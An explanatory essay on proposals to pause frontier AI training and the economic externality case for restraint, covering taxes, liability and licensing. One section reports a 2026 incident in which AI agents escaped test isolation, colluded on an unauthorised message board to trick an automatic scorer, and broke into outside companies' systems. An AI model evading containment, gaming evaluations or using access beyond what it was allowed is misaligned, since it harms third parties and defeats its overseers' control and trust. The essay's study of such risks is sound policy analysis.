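# Collective pauses on risky activity and the externality case for restraining AI training

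## What is a collective pause, and what would it stop?

In a collective pause, several actors temporarily stop a risky activity, each on the condition that the others stop too. Biologists paused experiments with recombinant DNA in this way in the 1970s. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed a collective pause on training the most capable AI models, and in 2026 the heads of the companies that build those models took up parts of the idea. The usual argument for a pause comes from economics. A developer collects the revenue from a powerful model, while part of the risk falls on people who had no say in building it.

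On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on security and on alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted on the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No rival had to do anything in response. Hours later the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, a close competitor, published an essay. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it increasingly makes such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating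 according to comparable standards".

Should Anthropic's rivals have had to stop too? That depends, to begin with, on what a company gives up when it stops.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers build a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability yet reached, in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network predicts the next fragment in a very large body of text and other data, and software then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates, to make its predictions slightly better. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the slowest and most expensive stage, and the one in which a model acquires its basic capabilities. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or proving a theorem, a grader scores the attempts,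 and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Here, "training run" means a computation that produces or improves a model, so both stages count.

Companies often give a finished model to their own staff before releasing it to the public. This internal use has become a separate safety question because staff use models to write code and run experiments for the next model. Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

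A company can stop at any one of these points and continue at the others. Anthropic has delayed pretraining of one model, full internal deployment of another and the launch of several more, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company also plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on its successors.

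Pretraining gets most of the attention in proposals for a pause because of its size. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a run uses, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a conventional model, in which every weight takes part in every prediction, engineers estimate it with a simple product:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments, called tokens, in the training data. For a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, C is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 3,800 years to do this training, and 20,000 such chips working together would take about ten weeks.

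A large training run is a distinct event, unlike most research. Somebody has to reserve and pay for a data centre's worth of chips for weeks, and pick a day to start. An outsider could in principle count such runs, but not the ideas that researchers try out on small machines. Few organisations can afford a large run. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that only "a very small pool of actors" had the capability. It called total computation a good proxy for a model's power and suggested that a pause could cover runs above some threshold.

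Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield the same capability from less compute, lets a later run stay under a limit that an equally capable earlier run would have exceeded. OpenAI now favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to each of the n text fragments that came next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ); a value of 8 means that it was about as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity tracks capability more closely than compute does, but a developer can only forecast it before a run, and comparisons between companies need the same test text and some correction for how each model splits text into fragments. An inspector could ask for a planned run's compute in advance.

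### Six choices behind any pause

Anyone who proposes a pause has to specify who stops, what stops, what triggers the stop, how long it lasts, who checks compliance, and what ends it. People who skip these choices tend to argue past each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. David Manheim, who took part, concluded that many opponents had been attacking something different from what the supporters had in mind.

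A pause can cover anyone from a single company to every country with enough chips. The developers most concerned about safety are the most likely to join a narrow pause, so a badly enforced one restrains them while less careful developers continue. Pauses also differ in which activities they stop. Anthropic's delay left its existing products on sale, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Its smaller-scale research also continued, which Amodei concedes will win back some of the lost time. Such exemptions feed suspicion about motives. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option of a temporary pause, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) observed that a halt is convenient for a company that would keep earning billions in revenue while its competitors stood still. This does not show that a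 pause would be wrong, but it is a reason to ask who benefits from the limits a proposer chooses.

A pause's trigger and its length are linked. The trigger can be an accident, a date, a measured capability or a company's own unease. In the 2023 debate, supporters of what Astral Codex Ten calls a "surgical pause" wanted to wait until just before AI became dangerous, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. They wanted the pause to last slightly less than the lead over the nearest rival, so if the rival were two years behind, it would last just under two years. Supporters admitted that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how long the lead really is, and they recommended very conservative guesses on both.

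A pause only stops something if the actor would otherwise have gone ahead, and this is hard to check. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule that out from an announcement, but they could with access to the company's schedules and computing clusters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", modelled on the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with some such evaluators.

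A pause can end on a set date or when the actors meet a condition. A date is easy to check, but it may arrive before anyone has made anything safer. With a condition, somebody has to judge whether the actors have met it, and the pause may last far longer than its supporters intended. Anthropic combined the two. It set January as the date and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then, so Anthropic alone judges whether the condition is met.

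### Unilateral, parallel and collective pauses

Anthropic's postponement was a unilateral pause, since it did not depend on what anyone else did. The press has noted its similarity to OpenAI's stop in September. But OpenAI stopped after one of its internal models got round security controls and reached the internet without authorisation, while Anthropic says that no incident prompted its delay. Such pauses are parallel rather than joint, because several actors hold back at about the same time but each does so for its own reasons and on its own terms.

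If a member of a collective pause restarts its run early, it breaks a commitment, and the others are free to restart too or to invoke whatever penalty they agreed on. Companies that pause in parallel have made no such commitment. In September 2026 the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), but this gave none of them a duty to the others. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had already told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

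A pause assumes that the work will resume, while a ban assumes that it will not unless someone makes the case for it. The distinction is less clear when a ban comes with conditions for lifting it. For example, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it.

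Under a licence, each developer can proceed once it shows that its own model meets a standard, whatever the others are doing. The law that Amodei now wants is close to this. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a particular model if they judged the risk unacceptable. A pause can also be a temporary step towards licensing. Manheim's version in the 2023 debate would have halted frontier training only until governments had set up an agency to review new models.

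Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes the researcher Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine onto a car already going 65 miles an hour.

### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known proposal for a collective pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. The letter called on every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.

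The letter addressed all labs, called for a pause that would "include all key actors", and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. In practice, this meant the handful of organisations able to train such a model. The letter was also fairly clear that products already on the market and AI research in general would continue. It was vaguer about which training would stop. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so even the institute's later suggestion of a compute threshold had no number to start from.

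The letter named no future trigger for a pause because it argued that the time had already come. The pause was to last at least six months, with no maximum. It was to be "public and verifiable", but the letter did not explain how anyone would verify it. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make compliant systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and policymakers were to speed up work on new regulators, auditing and liability rules. The Future of Life Institute conceded within days that these governance measures would take longer than six months. The letter did not settle whether the pause would end after a fixed time, which would leave much of the work undone, or when the protocols were ready, in which case six months was a guess at how long they would take.

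The six-month pause would perhaps have stopped very little. Astral Codex Ten reports that the organisers of the later debate could not find anyone to defend the six-month version, although many participants had signed the letter. According to the same account, most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big run anyway. The institute had answered the worry that foreign competitors would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. But a pause too short for competitors to catch up may also be too short to change what anyone does.

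No leading developer suspended training in response to the letter. By September 2023 more than 30,000 people had signed it, and the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) cited hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also alarming legislators. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed, complained in the same release that no new laws had passed. By then the institute had moved from calling for a pause towards recommending registration of large stocks of computing power, audits, and licences that developers could get only by proving their systems safe.

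### Pacing in place of a halt

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei judged that the 2023 proposal had "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he now thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Pacing, as he describes it, means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

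Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay that announced the postponed run. The two positions are consistent if he was rejecting a pause in AI development as a whole and postponing a single run at one company. Still, his position is closer to a pause than his wording suggests. He also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). For a company that reaches such a threshold with weak safeguards, this is a pause that lasts until its safeguards improve enough. Its rivals could continue training until they reached the same threshold.

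## When do the costs that training puts on others justify restraint?

A limit on training stops people from doing work they want to do and customers would pay for. The economic argument for imposing one anyway goes back to *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), by the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. He called an investor's gain from one more unit of resources its private net product, and the gain to everyone, including the investor, its social net product. Investors consider only the private product, so they keep putting money into an activity as long as the next pound earns more there than elsewhere, even if the activity also does damage that nobody can charge them for. The activity therefore grows past the point where another pound does any good overall.

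Pigou gave the examples of a landowner who preserves game, so that rabbits overrun the neighbour's fields, someone who builds a factory in a residential quarter, and someone who drives a car that wears out the road. In each case A does something that B pays for, and a third party, C, is worse off. A and B can't solve this by rewriting their contract, because C is not a party to it. Pigou therefore argued that the state could tax the activity or restrict it directly.

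On this reasoning, a developer expands its training until the extra revenue equals the extra cost to the company. If more training also adds to the expected harm to outsiders, society does best if the developer stops earlier, when the extra benefit equals the company's extra cost plus the extra harm. The greater the extra harm, the earlier that point comes. An externality is therefore an argument for less training, and for no training only if the harm outweighs the benefit from the first run onwards.

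Some losses to outsiders don't count toward the case for restraint. Pigou rejected as a "specious fallacy" the idea that an inventor should answer for the falling value of other people's old machines. When a new process lowers prices, buyers gain what the owners of the old machines lose, so society as a whole is no poorer. By the same reasoning, a software firm that loses its customers to a cheaper AI model suffers a real loss, but not one that justifies limiting training. Workers who lose their jobs and find no others are a harder case, since society also loses their output. The case for restraint has to rest on harms with no matching gain for others, such as accidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems.

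### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, in billions of dollars. A training run earns its developer 10 after costs and gives users another 30 in value above what they pay. With probability p, the run leads to a catastrophe in which the developer loses 50, which is everything the company is worth, and outsiders lose 10,000. For simplicity, the gains arrive whether or not the catastrophe happens.

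The developer gains on average if 10 − 50p > 0, so if p is below 20%.

Society gains on average if 40 − 10,050p > 0, so if p is below about 0.4%.

When the risk is between 0.4% and 20%, the developer goes ahead with a run that leaves society worse off on average. Above 20%, the developer cancels the run out of self-interest, and below 0.4%, a ban would do society more harm than good.

If p is 1%, the developer expects to gain 9.5 and society expects to lose 60.5. If p is 0.1%, the developer expects to gain 9.95 and society expects to gain about 30. The tenfold drop in risk turns society's expected loss into a gain but barely changes the developer's expected gain. Two people could agree on every step of Pigou's argument and still disagree about the run because one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 0.1%. Nobody can currently measure the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to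 tell these two estimates apart.

The developer's threshold also stays at 20% however bad the catastrophe gets for everyone else. A company can't lose more than it has, so it loses the same amount whether a disaster costs outsiders 10,000 or 100,000. The people who run the company would also suffer in a global catastrophe, which probably makes them more careful than if they considered only the company's losses, but each of them risks only one of the billions of lives at stake.

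### Could the parties bargain?

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) objected that economists in Pigou's tradition were looking at only one side of the problem. When a factory's smoke affects its neighbours, most economists wanted to make the owner liable for the damage. But giving the neighbours clean air imposes a cost on the factory, so the harm runs in both directions. Coase wrote that the problem is "to avoid the more serious harm" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Resolving Disputes*, 2023). If bargaining costs nothing, the parties can do this themselves, whichever side the law favours.

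In the invented run, at a risk of 1%, outsiders expect to lose 100, while the developer and its users together expect to gain 39.5. If the developer has a right to train, outsiders can pay the developer and users a total of 50 to cancel the run, which leaves both sides better off. If outsiders have a right to refuse the run, the developer and users can't offer them enough to accept it. Either way, the run doesn't happen. At a risk of 0.1%, outsiders expect to lose only 10, so the developer and users could buy their permission for 20. The run then goes ahead under either rule, though the rule determines who pays whom.

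Bargaining quickly fails with real outsiders. An expected loss of $100 billion, spread over about eight billion people, is $12.50 per person. Learning about the run and judging its risk would cost anyone more than that. Each person would also do better to let others pay, since cancelling the run protects everyone. If the law instead gave every outsider a veto, a single holdout could block even a clearly worthwhile run.

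Future generations can't take part in the negotiation, although they would bear much of the loss from a lasting catastrophe. Paying victims afterwards wouldn't work either, because the developer in the example is worth 50 and would owe 10,000, and nobody can compensate the dead. A developer could in principle pay people in advance for bearing the risk, but someone would then have to decide on their behalf what the risk is worth to them. Some people would also object on moral rather than economic grounds that exposing others to a risk of death without their consent is wrong, however much they are paid.

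Coase considered a world full of transaction costs in the later sections of his article, but according to *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, economists showed less interest in those than in the first four, which fill seven and a half of its forty-four pages. He wanted to compare the arrangements possible in that world, all of them imperfect, including government regulation. A regulator could overestimate the risk or listen too closely to companies that want to slow down their rivals. So the failure of bargaining doesn't prove that a pause would do better, though it removes the main reason to expect the market to solve the problem unaided. Governments can also bargain for their citizens, which cuts the number of parties from eight billion to about two hundred.

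Coase pointed out that preventing harm to one party harms another, and this is still true when bargaining fails. Stopping a training run harms its developer and the people who would have used the model, so any assessment of whether to stop it has to include those harms.

### The benefits that developers do not collect

Those benefits could be much larger than the example assumes. Pigou listed activities that markets undersupply because the investor can't charge everyone who gains, such as lighthouses and lamps at the doors of private houses. He ended the list with scientific research and invention, which he called the most important. When competitors copy an invention, prices fall and most of the benefit goes to the public.

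In 2004, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the American nonfarm economy since the Second World War had captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Who Gains from Innovation?* The figure combines an initial share of 7% with an estimate of how fast the innovator's profits decline.

If the developer in the example also captures 2.2% of the total gain, its 10 billion implies a total of about 455 billion, and other people gain 445 billion rather than 30 billion. Society's break-even probability then rises from 0.4% to about 4.5%, so the run with a 1% risk becomes worthwhile for society.

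| Probability of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain | Society's, if others gain 30 | Society's, if others gain 445 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | −60.5 | 354.5 |
| 0.1% | 9.95 | 29.95 | 444.95 |

The developer is still too bold, since it would accept any risk up to 20%. A developer is too bold when outsiders' loss is a larger multiple of its own loss than other people's gain is of its own gain, and too timid when that multiple is smaller. In the example, outsiders stand to lose 200 times as much as the developer, while other people gain only about 45 times as much, even on Nordhaus's figure. If outsiders stood to lose 2,000 in a catastrophe instead of 10,000, their loss would be only 40 times the developer's. The developer would then be slightly too cautious, and the right policy would be a subsidy. So someone who believes that AI can't do much worse than ordinary industrial accidents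 has good economic grounds for wanting more training.

I would not put much weight on 2.2% for any particular run, because it is an average over half a century of very different innovations. A developer with few rivals may keep a larger share. And if a competitor is about to release a similar model two months later, one company's run gives users only two months of earlier access. (The same substitution affects the risk, since the competitor's model may be just as dangerous.)

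A pause postpones the benefits of a run rather than cancelling them. In the original example with a risk of 0.1%, the run is worth doing. If a dollar next year is worth 5% less than a dollar today, waiting a year is still better as long as safety work brings the risk below about 0.085% by then. With the larger benefits of 445, waiting is a mistake even if the year removes the risk completely, because the delay costs more than the entire expected loss from a catastrophe. If nobody uses the time to make the run safer, a pause only delays the same risk.

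Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, though he has a commercial interest in the technology. If he is even partly right, some people would die during a long pause who would otherwise have lived.

### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

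It is hard to put a dollar amount on the possible loss of everyone's life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

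In Jones's simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a δ risk of extinction each year it is used. A planner keeps using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by δ. Jones estimates that this value is now about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year.

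With δ at 1%, the ratio is 10, so the planner uses the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. At γ = 1 this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and there is a one in three chance that everyone dies. At γ = 2 the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% risk that everyone dies. If δ is 2%, the ratio falls to 5, which is below today's value of life, and the planner never starts. Jones says that his risk figures are made up, but in these examples whether the planner uses the AI at all depends on whether δ is 1% or 2%, a difference that no one can currently detect.

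His second model treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment when society adopts AI. It also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10%, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
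| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth. Longer lives justify a much larger gamble, because the benefit is then of the same kind as the loss. Putting more weight on the future makes the planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth, but can make the planner accept far more risk if AI also extends lives, because every future generation would live longer.

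These limits are well above the 0.4% in the worked example because the potential benefit is much larger: permanently faster growth for the whole economy, rather than the value of one training run. Jones's planner decides for everyone, and everyone shares the gains and the danger, so the model contains no externality. It can help estimate how much risk society might accept, but not whether a private company would stay within that limit. The acceptable risk would also vary from person to person. Jones notes that poor people would accept larger gambles than rich people because they have more to gain from growth. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse.

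His model leaves out safety work, and he says that it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen as far as it can. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, added the option to wait to the model. Its original table contained a coding error, and an August 2025 update reported that, with corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### Does waiting teach anyone anything?

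In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model the gap between companies' interests and society's, and ask how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that might be harmful. Each sector of their economy can keep the old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is harmful, a disaster eventually reveals this, and a sector that has already switched may be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people can do more harm with a better tool, so the damage grows with the technology's capability.

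As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. Suppose that they start with a 20% belief that the technology is harmful, and that a harmful technology would have a 10% chance per year of revealing itself (my figures, for illustration). After ten quiet years their belief is down to about 8%. At every point, a sector should switch only if

gain from switching now > (chance of a disaster now) × (chance of being stuck) × (loss if stuck)

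The right-hand side shrinks as confidence grows, so the least dangerous sectors should switch first and the others should follow, slowly at first and then faster. A less obvious result is that when damages are large, a technology that improves faster should, after an initial period, spread more slowly. This is because its potential damage also grows faster, and a short delay sacrifices only a small part of its benefits, most of which lie far in the future.

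Private firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. The sectors that should wait the longest might also adopt it first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for social media platforms and disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the right taxes for each sector would fix this. Without those taxes, a government could still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

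Much of this depends on their model's assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that regulators discover harms only through use, and that wider use reveals them sooner. The paper, published in a journal in 2025, uses a model with two periods. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that using AI is worth 1 in each period but does damage of 3 in each period if it is harmful, which has a probability of 40%. Benefits and harms in the second period count for 90% as much as those in the first. Full adoption in the first period loses 0.2 on average, but by the end of that period everyone knows whether the AI is harmful, and they drop it if it is. The 60% chance of carrying on safely is worth 0.54, which outweighs the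 expected initial loss, so it is better to adopt at once.

If society can't withdraw the AI after learning that it is harmful, the same calculation gives an overall loss of 0.38, which again favours caution. So the disagreement is about whether people can learn about the danger without experiencing it, and whether they can undo a mistake. The answers differ by type of harm. A school that finds chatbots are hurting its pupils' learning can probably withdraw some of the chatbots, although Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that even this would be easy. Gans concentrates on harms like misinformation, job losses and weaker cybersecurity, which resemble those of earlier technologies. A catastrophe that kills most people would leave few people to apply the lesson.

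Gans's point lends some support to the "surgical pause", whose backers want to delay a pause until models are advanced enough to learn from. But researchers could also study such a model in a laboratory before the public uses it, which is closer to the learning Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

### Does training itself harm outsiders?

All three papers model the use of AI rather than its training. If a developer could reliably keep a finished model contained until it was safe, outsiders would have little reason to object to the training run, and regulators could concentrate on release. Training matters to outsiders if a model can do harm before release, or if the controls between training and release are likely to fail. OpenAI provided an example of both in the summer of 2026.

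In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly an internal research model that it had never planned to release. Many copies ran as agents that could take actions on a computer, and each was supposed to be isolated from the internet and from the others. They got around the isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a "warning shot".

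Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the investigation that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

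The break-in happened during an evaluation, but the behaviour had started in training. From May onwards, agents in OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs found ways to contact one another and reach the internet, although many of the runs allowed neither. During one run, attempts to get round the limits of the test environment became more common, and OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour. One of its teams noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how far the activity went. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. A ban on release would therefore not have prevented the incident, but a limit on training might have, as might better isolation and monitoring.

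According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also took over part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. None of these firms had agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment, so the damage to them was an externality in Pigou's sense.

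The harm was also small. Amodei, who uses the incident to argue for a slower pace, accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its own research, since agents had also gained control of one of its research clusters. Nobody has published a full account of the losses on either side, and the METR and Redwood investigators did not examine the extent of the break-in. But a developer has a strong reason to prevent another accident if the last one harmed it about as much as it harmed outsiders. The case for outside restraint depends on much larger accidents, in which outsiders would bear nearly all of the loss.

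Any estimate of how likely such accidents are is conjecture. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as these were, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Models would first have to become far better at spreading and at keeping control of captured machines, they would have to keep misbehaving in the same ways, and defenders would have to fail to improve in time. The July incident makes the last two conditions easier to believe, because a leading developer went weeks without noticing that agents were working together on its own systems. But the incident isn't enough to estimate the probability that the worked example requires.

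The incident also offers some evidence that less drastic precautions would work. OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards in its public products. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If these results also apply to more capable models, a developer could remove much of the risk without delaying a run for long. But OpenAI produced them itself, after it knew what to look for, and the outside investigators did not assess its safeguards.

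## Why suspend training rather than tax it, insure it or sue for the damage?

Governments usually deal with an activity's harmful side effects without stopping the activity. They tax petrol, make drivers buy insurance, let accident victims sue, and license new aircraft. Similar measures could apply to AI training, and would let a developer continue if it paid for the harm or reduced it. A suspension stops careful developers along with careless ones, so anyone proposing one has to explain why a milder measure would fail.

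| Instrument | When it affects the developer | Who has to estimate the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on risk | Before each run | The government |
| Compulsory insurance | Before each run | Insurers |
| Liability | After someone suffers harm | The developer, and later a court |
| Licence | Before each run or release | A regulator, one model at a time |
| Suspension | Before any run it covers | Whoever imposes it, for all the runs at once |

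### A tax on risk

A tax equal to the expected harm to outsiders would make a developer take that harm into account. In the invented run from the previous section, a catastrophe costs outsiders $10,000 billion, so at a risk of 1% the tax is $100 billion. The developer expects to gain $9.5 billion before tax, so it cancels the run, which is the right result. At a risk of 0.1% the tax is $10 billion and the expected gain before tax is $9.95 billion, so the developer cancels again, although society would have been about $30 billion better off with the run.

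The tax fails in the second case because the developer doesn't collect the 30 billion that users gain. The right charge is the harm to outsiders minus that benefit. This is a tax of 70 billion if the risk is 1% and a subsidy of 20 billion if it is 0.1%, so officials who disagreed about the risk would disagree about whether to tax the developer or pay it.

If officials could measure risk, a tax on it would have an advantage over a suspension, because a developer could cut its tax bill by making its training run safer. Compute is much easier to measure, but a tax on compute charges a careful developer as much as a reckless one that uses the same amount.

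### Taxes and limits when costs are uncertain

Most economists would rather tax an activity than limit it. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), found little theoretical support for this as a general preference. A regulator who knew all the costs and benefits could get the same result either way, and would need the same information to set the right tax or the right limit. The two differ when the regulator is unsure what restraint will cost. A tax fixes the price of the activity and leaves its amount uncertain, while a limit does the reverse.

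Suppose a regulator expects developers to carry out ten large training runs a year under a tax of $5 billion per run, but the number could turn out to be five or fifteen. Assume for simplicity that developers collect all the benefits and that each run does $5 billion of expected harm. The tax then works well in every case, because developers carry out only the runs that are worth more than the harm. A cap of ten used instead of the tax would block five worthwhile runs if the number is fifteen. If it is five, the cap could let through up to five runs that do more harm than good.

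Now suppose defenders can keep up with only ten new models a year, so the first ten runs are harmless and each later one does 100 billion of harm. Under the tax, developers carry out five extra runs in a busy year, which do 500 billion of harm. A cap of ten runs would prevent this and cost developers 40 billion if each of the five runs was worth 8 billion to them.

The rule compares how quickly the harm from an extra run rises as the number of runs grows with how quickly the loss from giving up another run rises as the limit tightens. According to Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, a government should set a price if the first slope is smaller and a quantity if it is larger. When harm rises steeply, even a small overshoot does a lot of damage, so fixing the quantity is safer. When the loss from restraint rises steeply, a limit set slightly too low gives up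 a lot, so fixing the price is safer. Weitzman's extreme example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them is wasteful because some can do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price could bring too few planes, and people would die.

Later work gives further reasons to prefer limits. In a survey of research on pollutants that build up over time, Karp and Hoel (2001) report that limits do better when the pollutant lasts longer. The weights of a dangerous model may last in a similar way, since nobody can reliably recall a stolen copy. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, considers regulators who can't put probabilities on how fast the cost of cutting emissions rises, and finds that well-chosen permits then beat the best tax. AI regulators know at least as little, although Hill's results are about carbon.

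The choice between a tax and a limit depends partly on how AI risk grows. A tax fits reasonably well if each new model makes cybercrime a little worse. A limit fits better if developers could suddenly lose control once models pass some level of capability, but nobody knows where that level is, and a regulator could easily set the limit above it. A pause is a limit with a quota of zero for the training runs it covers. Steeply rising harm justifies that quota only if the next run could cause the damage.

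### Liability after the harm

Under liability, no official has to estimate the risk in advance. A developer that has to pay for the harm it causes will take that harm into account, and it usually knows its models better than a regulator does. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

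The developer in the hypothetical training run is worth only $50 billion, so it couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Shavell discusses this elsewhere as the judgment-proof problem.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit also weakens liability for smaller accidents. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing a cyberattack that does 20 billion of damage. With full liability, the developer would spend up to 1 billion to rule out the attack. If victims could trace the attack to its source only one time in four, the developer would spend only up to 250 million. A court could make up for this by awarding four times the damage, but that 80 billion is again more than the developer has.

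Regulation is imperfect too, because regulators know too little to set exactly the right standard. For this reason, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Amodei took a similar position in November 2026, in a passage that thezvi quotes. He wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law, but he doesn't think liability alone is enough to ensure safety. thezvi, who often criticises Amodei, agrees on both points.

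Amodei's version depends on fault, which limits its effect on training. A court would ask how carefully the developer carried out a training run, but hardly ever whether the run was worth doing. If a run is dangerous even with the best available precautions, a developer that took all of them might owe nothing. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it was careful, so it has a reason to drop such a run, provided it could afford the damages.

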